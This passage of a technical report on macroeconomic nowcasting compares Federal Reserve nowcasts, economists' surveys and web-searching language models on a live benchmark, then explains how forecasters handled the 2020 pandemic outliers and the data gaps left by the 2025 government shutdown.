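| 4 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Same week | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

In expansions, the nowcast was worse than the historical mean until about four weeks before the release, and hardly better after that. In recessions it was far better, and Siliverstovs puts the reduction in mean squared error at about 90 percent, or roughly 68 percent in RMSE. In the last row, the seven recession quarters account for over 90 percent of the total reduction in squared error, so the overall figure of 0.64 is unrepresentative of almost every quarter.

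His choice of benchmark matters too. In expansions, an autoregression with two lags had an RMSE up to 9 percent higher than that of the historical mean. Most of the studies covered earlier report RMSEs relative to an AR benchmark, which may make their models look somewhat more useful in calm periods than they are.

The New York Fed has published the nowcast only since 2016. Its staff reconstructed the nowcasts for 2002–2015 from archived vintages, using a model designed after the financial crisis, so the impressive results for 2007–09 come from a real-time test rather than a published record. The live nowcasts in the sample cover four years of expansion and the first half of 2020. In the spring of 2020, they came very close to the eventual collapse in GDP about two months before the release, but then moved away from it.

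The bank suspended the nowcast in 2021 and brought it back in September 2023 with a redesigned model that allows for outliers and changing volatility. Siliverstovs tested the old model, whose advantage came in recession. The new model has a much shorter record, and its first two years included no recession.

### Inflation and unemployment

Edward Knotek and Saeed Zaman designed the Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast, which covers headline and core inflation in both the CPI and the PCE index. It needs very few series. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, list them as daily oil prices, weekly gasoline prices, and the monthly CPI and PCE figures.

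The model changes its equations as data arrive. Before the CPI for a month comes out, energy prices provide most of the new information. For example, if gasoline makes up 3 percent of the consumer basket, a 10 percent rise in its price adds about 0.3 points to headline inflation for the month. Once the CPI is out, the model uses it to nowcast the PCE index, which follows about two weeks later. Core inflation has no such early indicator, so the model mostly extrapolates recent months.

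In their 2017 paper, *Nowcasting U.S. Headline and Core Inflation*, Knotek and Zaman tested the method on real-time data. It predicted headline inflation more accurately than two surveys of economists, the Blue Chip survey and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and core inflation about as accurately. This fits the model's main advantage, which is that it uses daily energy prices, while a survey is out of date soon after the economists answer it. But Knotek and Zaman were testing their own method on past data, so the results are weaker evidence than the nowcasts the bank has published since.

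Like Barnichon and Nekarda's model, CHURN, the Chicago Fed's nowcast of the unemployment rate, starts from the rates at which people lose and find jobs. It adds private data from companies such as Google and the job site Indeed, and updates weekly. CHURN is too new to have a long record. Its inputs also include the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast from the financial data company's survey of economists. The two forecasts are therefore not independent, and if CHURN proves accurate, part of the credit will belong to those economists.

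### Economists and Federal Reserve staff

The Atlanta Fed sees no compelling evidence that GDPNow is more accurate than professional forecasters. Higgins's more recent comparison with the Blue Chip survey of about 50 economists is more favourable to GDPNow. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points, excluding 2020 and a few quarters in which annual revisions or a shutdown complicated the comparison.

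| Period | Quarters | GDPNow, 20 days before release | GDPNow, final | Blue Chip, 20 days before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 16 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 2021–mid-2025 | 17 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.12 |

GDPNow was more accurate than the economists in both periods, and the gap widened after the pandemic. The last three weeks of data did not improve its accuracy in either period, perhaps by chance. With so few quarters, one or two bad misses by the economists could explain much of the later gap. GDPNow's creator made the comparison himself, although anyone can check the GDPNow figures he used against the published nowcasts.

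The timing matters more than the table suggests. For 2011–2019, Higgins calculated which weighted average of GDPNow and the Wall Street Journal survey would have been most accurate:

| Days before advance estimate | Best weight on GDPNow, combined with survey | Best weight on GDPNow, combined with New York Fed |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 48 | About 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 18 | About 0.4 | 0.70 |

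At the start of the period, GDPNow was less accurate than most of the individual economists and added nothing to their average. From the middle of the period, it was slightly more accurate than the typical economist, and it improved the consensus when combined with it but was not a substitute for it. If GDPNow is at 3.0 percent and the survey is at 2.0, a weight of 0.4 on GDPNow gives a combined nowcast of 2.4. Higgins chose these weights with hindsight, and their difference from zero is only borderline significant. A simple average of the two would be reasonable in the last seven weeks.

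GDPNow also varies more than the survey forecasts. Between 2014 and 2019, its final nowcasts had a standard deviation of 1.07 percentage points, close to the 1.11 of actual growth, while the Blue Chip forecasts had one of 0.69. Economists tend to keep their forecasts near the average, which is safe in calm quarters.

The staff of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington make their own nowcasts for policymakers. They follow the BEA's methods in detail, as GDPNow does, but can add judgement. According to the Atlanta Fed, their projections of the advance estimate of GDP have generally been more accurate than those of simple statistical models. The Board publishes these projections only after five to six years, so outsiders cannot yet compare them with GDPNow's for the difficult quarters of 2025. For unemployment, however, Barnichon and Nekarda's flow model beat the staff's near-term forecasts.

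### Language models with web search

Testing large language models on past figures risks leakage from their training data, as it does with other pretrained models. Zhao and her co-authors avoid this with LiveMacroEval, a benchmark in which models nowcast figures that have not yet been released. For each of 16 U.S. indicators, each model searches the web and gives an estimate every hour until the official release. The main test covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. It included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, along with the Bloomberg consensus, the regional Fed nowcasts and an automatically chosen time-series model.

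The researchers score the nowcasts in two unusual ways. The first asks how well they predict the stock market's reaction to each release. From past data, the researchers estimated how much share prices move when an indicator differs from the Bloomberg consensus. A CPI figure one standard deviation above the consensus, for instance, lowers them by about 0.11 percent. A model that expects such a figure therefore implicitly predicts that fall. The score is

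(C − M) / (C + M)

where M is the sum of the model's squared errors in predicting the market reactions, and C is the same sum for a forecast of no reaction, which is what the consensus implies. A model that always repeats the consensus scores zero.

GPT-5 effectively tied with the consensus, scoring 0.004, which means its squared errors were 0.8 percent lower. The other three models scored below zero. Zhao and colleagues found that the models did better than the consensus on production and housing, and worse on consumer spending and inflation.

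The second score comes from simulated bets. Prediction markets sell contracts that pay one dollar if, for example, GDP growth falls within a certain range. Every hour the researchers bet one dollar on the range that contained the model's nowcast. If the contract cost 25 cents, a correct bet made a profit of three dollars. If it cost 80 cents, the profit was only 25 cents, because most traders already expected that outcome.

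| Target | Result of the simulated bets |
|---|---|
| GDP | All four models made money, and three did better than GDPNow; the New York Fed did best |
| Unemployment | The best model did better than the Chicago Fed |
| CPI | The Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus did better than all four models |

These results are weaker than they look. All 1,423 of GPT-5's GDP bets in the March window depended on the same GDP figure. The betting results also cover only the February and March windows, which is far too short a period to rank the models against GDPNow.

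The scoring also does not reflect the size of errors. A nowcast loses the whole dollar whether it misses the correct range by 0.1 points or by three. Share prices move for many reasons, so even a model that predicted every release perfectly would not reach the maximum stock-market score of 1, and an accurate nowcast can lose points if the market reacts unusually.

Shortly before the release of first-quarter GDP in April 2026, most of GPT-5's nowcasts of GDP growth were between 2.1 and 2.3 percent. The advance estimate was 2.0 percent, so these were very good for GDP nowcasts. For March unemployment, its nowcasts were between 4.40 and 4.45 percent, and the official rate was 4.3 percent. That error of 0.10 to 0.15 points is about the size of an ordinary monthly change in the rate, so GPT-5 seems to have had little useful information about that month.

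Zhao and her co-authors found no sign that models with web access simply copied GDPNow or the surveys. The models' numbers did not converge on the published nowcasts as the release approached, and GPT-5's large revisions did not cluster around the Fed banks' updates. But the models had instructions to look up trackers and expert consensus. They may well have used the published nowcasts as one input among many, so their accuracy is not fully independent of the systems they were compared with.

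In July and August 2026 the researchers tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a team, with one agent researching and another checking the research. The team scored 0.020 on the stock-market measure, compared with −0.080 for the same model alone. Much of the improvement came from staying closer to the consensus. The single model's nowcasts implied surprises averaging 0.97 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for the team's nowcasts and 0.62 for the actual surprises. Moving closer to the consensus automatically brings a negative score closer to zero, but the team also predicted the direction of the surprise correctly 54 percent of the time, up from 38 percent.

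All the models in these tests date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best language models can do at the end of 2026. Scores for newer models will also become outdated, because a live GDP record grows by only one figure a quarter and developers now replace their models almost as often.

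## Forecasting when data are extreme or missing

The models described so far depend on past relationships between series and on data being released roughly on schedule. In the spring of 2020, most figures came out, but they were far outside the range of earlier data. In October 2025, much of the federal government was closed, and some figures for that month will never exist.

### How one month can change a model

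Unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, about a hundred times its typical monthly change (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020, *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*). Payroll employment fell by about 15 percent, nearly 16 times the previous one-month record (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*). Real income rose by about 12 percent in the same month.

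Least squares gives such months enormous weight because it works with squares and products. Suppose an equation predicts this month's change in unemployment from last month's:

Δuₜ = φΔuₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The estimate of φ is the sum of the products Δuₜ × Δuₜ₋₁ divided by the sum of the squares of Δuₜ₋₁. In 400 ordinary months with a typical change of 0.15 points, the squares add up to 9. If φ is 0.2, the products add up to 1.8. Now add one observation in which unemployment rises by 10 points and then falls by 1.5. It adds 100 to the squares and −15 to the products, so the estimate becomes

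(1.8 − 15) / (9 + 100) = −0.12

One observation has 11 times the weight of the previous 33 years. The equation previously predicted that a small rise in unemployment would continue, but it now predicts a partial reversal.

Factors have the same problem. If two unrelated series, each with a variance of 1 over 400 months, both fall by 30 standard deviations in one extra month, their correlation rises from 0 to 0.69, and the first principal component explains 85 percent of the variation instead of 50 percent. A model estimated on these data would treat the two series as strongly correlated in ordinary months too.

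McCracken and Ng treat outliers as missing when they estimate factors. They found that the dominant factors were insensitive to outliers, but their data ended before the pandemic.

Extreme data can distort a forecast even when they don't affect the estimated coefficients, because the forecast also depends on the latest values. Carriero and colleagues note that in an autoregression without a constant, the forecast h months ahead is φʰ times the latest value. If φ is 0.9 and the latest value is 10 points above normal, the forecast six months ahead is still 5.3 points above normal, even if the forecaster estimated φ on data that ended years earlier. That forecast is good if the shock fades at the usual speed, but the 2020 shock faded much faster.

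### Dropping the months

Schorfheide and Song (2021) provide the cleanest test in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, because they published their forecasts as the pandemic unfolded. Every month from April 2020 to August 2021, they ran an eleven-variable model they had designed years earlier. They estimated the coefficients on data up to January 2020 and used later data only as the starting point for the forecasts.

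| Forecast made at end of | Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | GDP growth, second quarter (not annualized) | −2.8% | −9.4% |
| April 2020 | Unemployment, second quarter | 5.2% | 13.1% |
| May 2020 | GDP through 2021, relative to December 2019 | 15–20% lower | Back to its earlier level by mid-2021 |
| May 2020 | Unemployment through 2021 | Above 13% | Below 6% by mid-2021 |

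The April forecast failed because the monthly data ended in March, when the collapse had barely begun. The May forecast failed because the model now had April's data and projected lasting effects, which large shocks had always had in its estimation sample. The Survey of Professional Forecasters was closer for GDP both times, since economists could read about the lockdowns and expect them to end.

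Dropping the pandemic months from the estimation reduced the forecast error. When Schorfheide and Song included them, the May forecast put GDP more than 40 percent below its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2020. Without them, the predicted shortfall was about 20 percent, still far too large. By June the difference between the two versions had shrunk.

From July 2020 the unchanged model was about as accurate as the professional forecasters. Its GDP forecasts in the second half of the year were better than theirs, and its December forecast of unemployment was very accurate. But unemployment fell faster than in the model's July forecast, and the actual path was outside that forecast's 90 percent interval.

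Because a forecaster cannot end the sample in January 2020 forever, Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping only March to June 2020. They had only 17 monthly forecasts and six surveys, so they compared charts instead of calculating RMSEs. The published version, *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (Schorfheide and Song, 2024), reaches the same conclusion.

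### Scaling the shocks

Lenza and Primiceri keep the extreme months but let their shocks be larger:

yₜ = c + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

The scale sₜ equals 1 before March 2020, takes a separate value in each of March, April and May, and then declines gradually towards 1. In their monthly U.S. model, the estimates for those three months were about 17, 70 and 20. Dividing both sides of the equation by sₜ gives an ordinary VAR in which each month has a weight of 1/sₜ², so April 2020 has about one five-thousandth of the weight of a normal month.

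In the unemployment example, the troublesome observation is the one that explains May's change, so its scale is 20 and its weight is 1/400. It adds 0.25 to the sum of squares and −0.04 to the sum of products. The estimate of φ is then 0.19, nearly the same as the 0.20 from dropping the observation. Lenza and Primiceri also found, with their full model, that scaling gave almost the same estimated dynamics as ending the sample in February 2020, while treating the pandemic as ordinary data produced explosive dynamics.

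The two remedies give different margins of error. Lenza and Primiceri wrote in 2020 that ignoring the recent data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". If the excess scale shrinks by 20 percent a month, as they assumed before later data were available, sₜ is still 16 in June 2020 and 2.3 in May 2021, so the typical shock in the model is more than twice its normal size a year after the worst was over.

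That turned out to be too cautious. Schorfheide and Song added the scaling to their own model and compared its January and July 2021 forecasts with those from dropping the months. The central forecasts of unemployment were similar, and the January forecast of GDP was slightly better with scaling. But the intervals were much wider, and those for GDP were unreasonably wide, because the estimated scale declined too slowly. The abstract of Lenza and Primiceri (2022), *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, uses the milder wording "may underestimate uncertainty".

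The July unemployment forecast from the model without scaling shows that the warning still applied to some extent in mid-2020. Dropping four months is a good default for estimating coefficients today. Someone forecasting during a crisis should also widen the intervals.

### Fat tails and flexible models

Dropping and scaling both require the forecaster to specify when the extreme period began. Carriero and colleagues wanted a model that could detect outliers by itself, including future ones with other causes. A VAR with ordinary stochastic volatility treats a sudden spike as a lasting increase in volatility, so its forecast intervals stay very wide afterwards.

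Their version adds two kinds of temporary spike. In any month, each variable has a small probability of an outlier that multiplies its volatility by between 2 and 20. The errors also follow a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With five degrees of freedom, for instance, the weight on an error of z standard deviations is

6 / (5 + z²)

This is 1 for an error of one standard deviation, 0.43 for three and 0.001 for 70. The estimates therefore discount extreme months automatically.

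In a test with 16 monthly variables, the forecasts after March 2020 were less extreme than those from a VAR with constant volatility, and the intervals were narrower than with ordinary stochastic volatility. Carriero and colleagues call this a subjective assessment. Their longer test, on 1975–2017, is firmer evidence. In it, the model with both kinds of spike was modestly more accurate than ordinary stochastic volatility, so allowing for spikes did not reduce accuracy in normal times. The data were all monthly, so the test did not cover GDP.

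Nonparametric models let the relation between variables change when the data are extreme. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) replaces the linear equations of a mixed-frequency VAR with sums of regression trees. A tree can put April 2020 in its own branch, so that month doesn't affect predictions for ordinary months. But the prediction for the next collapse then depends on a single episode. The paper uses euro area data, so it gives no direct evidence on U.S. GDP or unemployment. Hauzenberger and colleagues tested a Gaussian process on U.S. data and found that its forecasts barely changed in response to April's figures, while those from their linear model changed too much.

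These remedies mainly prevent one extreme quarter from distorting forecasts for years afterwards. They would not have made a forecast from April 2020 accurate, because the relevant data did not yet exist.

Among the published nowcasts, the New York Fed's changed the most, and its 2023 redesign allows for outliers. Others did not change their methods. According to Schorfheide and Song, the Weekly Economic Index, which Lewis, Mertens and Stock introduced early in the pandemic, does not treat the second quarter of 2020 as an outlier.

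### Late data and data never collected

Government shutdowns can delay data releases. Statistical agencies were closed from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019, and the January 2019 FRED-QD file had no value for 87 series in the fourth quarter of 2018. The usual number is about 40, according to McCracken and Ng. The delayed figures could still fill this longer ragged edge later. A backtest that assumes normal publication delays would give a model almost 50 values that no forecaster had at the time.

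The shutdown of 1 October to 12 November 2025 lasted 43 days and also left permanent gaps:

| Figure | What happened |
|---|---|
| September CPI | Published on 24 October instead of 15 October |
| October payroll employment | Published with November's figure on 16 December |
| October unemployment rate | Never collected |
| October CPI | No report; prices from surveys never collected |

Payroll figures come from a survey of employers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could still collect those for October 2025 afterwards. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, which BLS did not conduct for October and will not conduct retroactively. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that collecting October price data later would have been costly and possibly inaccurate. The October gaps were the first in the monthly unemployment rate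 since 1948 and in the CPI since 1921, according to *Phantom Figures* (O'Trakoun, 2025).

The household survey took time to return to normal. Households take part for several months in a row, and the sample kept rotating while nobody was conducting interviews. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that a quarter of the households in November's sample were therefore answering for the first time, compared with an eighth in a normal month.

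### The gap in the databases

FRED does not fill in values that the source never reported, according to the FRED Blog's *A blank space*. For example, FRED's *Unemployment Rate (UNRATE)* page shows 4.4 percent for September 2025, a dot in place of a value for October and 4.5 percent for November. FRED-MD takes the series from FRED, so its users should expect a blank for October too.

Transforming the data lengthens the gap. The unemployment rate has code 2, the change from the previous month, so a missing October value also removes November's. The CPI has code 6, which needs three consecutive months, so the October, November and December values are all lost.

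A program that fills gaps after the transformation, as McCracken and Ng's factor procedure does, has to estimate three values for the CPI, and these may not agree with the published rise in prices between September and November. It is safer to fill in October's price level first and then apply the transformation.

Quarterly averages hide the gap. FRED's *How are Missing Values Treated in Average, Sum, and End of Period* states that averages ignore missing values inside a series, so the value for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the average of November and December. If FRED-QD follows the same rule, its file has a normal-looking number for that quarter.

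For a series with a trend, the two-month average is wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose prices rise 0.25 percent a month from a September level of 100:

| Months in the average | Fourth-quarter level | Fourth-quarter inflation, annual rate | First-quarter inflation, annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, November, December | 100.50 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| November, December | 100.63 | 3.5% | 2.5% |

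Leaving out the month with the lowest price level adds half a point to inflation in one quarter and subtracts it from the next. The model's data would then show a jump and a fall in inflation that never happened. The unemployment rate doesn't trend upward as the price level does, and October counts for only a third of the quarterly average, so the error is small. If the rate follows a random walk with monthly shocks of 0.14 points, the midpoint of September and November differs from October's rate by about 0.10 points, which changes the quarterly average by 0.03 points.

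Quarterly labour productivity and cost figures use both the household survey and the CPI, according to BLS's *Productivity program treatment of missing October 2025 source data*, so the agency also had to account for the missing month there. FRED-QD includes productivity and cost series, but its table has no column to mark a number as partly estimated, which makes these gaps harder to see.

### Filling in October's inflation

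The Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast needs monthly inflation rates, and in December 2025 it had neither October's nor November's. BLS had published November's price level, but a monthly rate also requires the level for October. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) describes the solution, illustrated here with invented numbers:

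1. Take the model's own nowcast of October inflation as it stood on 17 December, the day before the November report. Suppose it was 0.20 percent.
2. Apply it to September's price level. If that was 100, October's estimated level is 100.20.
3. Compare this with the published November level. If that was 100.25, November's implied inflation is 100.25/100.20 − 1, or 0.05 percent.

The two rates always combine to give the published change from September to November, so if the October nowcast was 0.1 points too high, November's rate is about 0.1 points too low. The bank warns that neither figure is official.

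It chose a different method for its Median CPI, a measure of trend inflation. There the Cleveland Fed's *Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data* (2025) gives both months the same rate:

g = (P₁₁ / P₉)^½ − 1

P₉ and P₁₁ are the September and November price levels. BLS did something similar for seasonal adjustment, setting October to the geometric mean of the two neighbouring months. But to calculate November's index, the agency carried September's prices forward to October, which amounts to assuming no inflation in that month. The same two-month rise can therefore look very different:

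| Method | October inflation | November inflation | Change in inflation, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's nowcast for October | 0.20% | 0.05% | −0.15 points |
| Equal rates | 0.125% | 0.125% | 0 |
| October prices carried forward | 0 | 0.25% | +0.25 points |

A model that follows code 6 uses the last column, where even the sign depends on the method. An equal split is the most neutral choice for such a model because it adds no unobserved movement.

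The missing October rents distorted the CPI until April 2026. BLS surveys each group of rented homes every six months and takes the sixth root of the six-month change as the monthly rate. It had no new data for the October group, so it carried that group's April rents forward. If rents were rising 0.3 percent a month, this left the rent index 0.3 percent too low until April 2026, when the same group showed a full year's increase. The sixth root of that increase is about 0.6 percent, twice the true monthly rate. Rents, including the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes, make up roughly a third of the CPI, so the catch-up would have added about 0.1 percentage points to April's inflation. A forecaster could have known this months in advance.

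### Why the Kalman filter copes better than MIDAS

The Kalman filter routinely handles a missing month by skipping the missing series and relying on the others. In the earlier example with industrial production, suppose that the Federal Reserve never published May's figure. The variance of June's factor, before any data for June, would be 0.050 instead of 0.046, so the filter would give June's production slightly more influence, with a gain of 0.23 instead of 0.22. Schorfheide and Song used the same feature to drop the extreme months of 2020 by treating those data as missing.

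The filter can still lose information if the model uses monthly growth rates, because November's rate is missing too. The forecaster can recover that information by adding a measurement equation that sets the published two-month change equal to the sum of the unobserved October and November rates. Schorfheide and Song's model uses price levels, so November's level enters directly.

A MIDAS regression needs a value for every month in its window because it calculates a weighted sum of them. Leaving out the affected quarters when estimating the equation does little harm, but the forecaster cannot leave out the quarter that needs a nowcast. A missing value also stays in the window for a long time. With twelve monthly inflation rates, the first complete window runs from December 2025 to November 2026.

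One option is to estimate an equation that also leaves out the corresponding month in all past quarters. But the gap moves back one place with each new month of data, so every update needs another equation. Filling in the value is simpler, and when only one month in twelve is missing, the choice of method should rarely change a GDP nowcast by much.

### Why imputed values should not count as outcomes

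A filled-in value contains no information beyond the data and assumptions that produced it. If a forecaster enters the Kalman filter's own prediction for May's production as if it were a published figure, the estimate of the factor stays the same, but its variance falls from 0.040 to 0.024, which overstates the estimate's precision.

The same mistake can make a nowcast look more accurate than it was. In the Cleveland Fed example, the nowcast and the "outcome" for October are both 0.20 percent, so the error is zero by construction. If the model also predicted 0.20 percent for November, its error against the implied 0.05 percent is 0.15 percentage points, which combines the errors for both months. A fair test compares the predicted two-month rise of 0.40 percent with the published 0.25 percent.

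There is no official unemployment rate for October to compare estimates with. The Chicago Fed's model put it at 4.35 percent in late October, according to MNI's *US LABOR MARKET*. Interpolating between the September and November rates gives 4.45 percent on current data, but gave 4.50 percent in December 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported November's rate as 4.6 percent. The share of insured workers claiming benefits stayed flat at 1.3 percent, but O'Trakoun points out that this measure can miss new entrants to the labour force and people whose benefits have run out.

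An evaluation of monthly unemployment nowcasts should leave out October 2025. Scoring against 4.35 percent would make the Chicago Fed's nowcast perfect, and scoring against the midpoint would favour any model that assumes smooth changes. For the quarter, the evaluation can compare the forecasts for November and December with the rates that BLS published.
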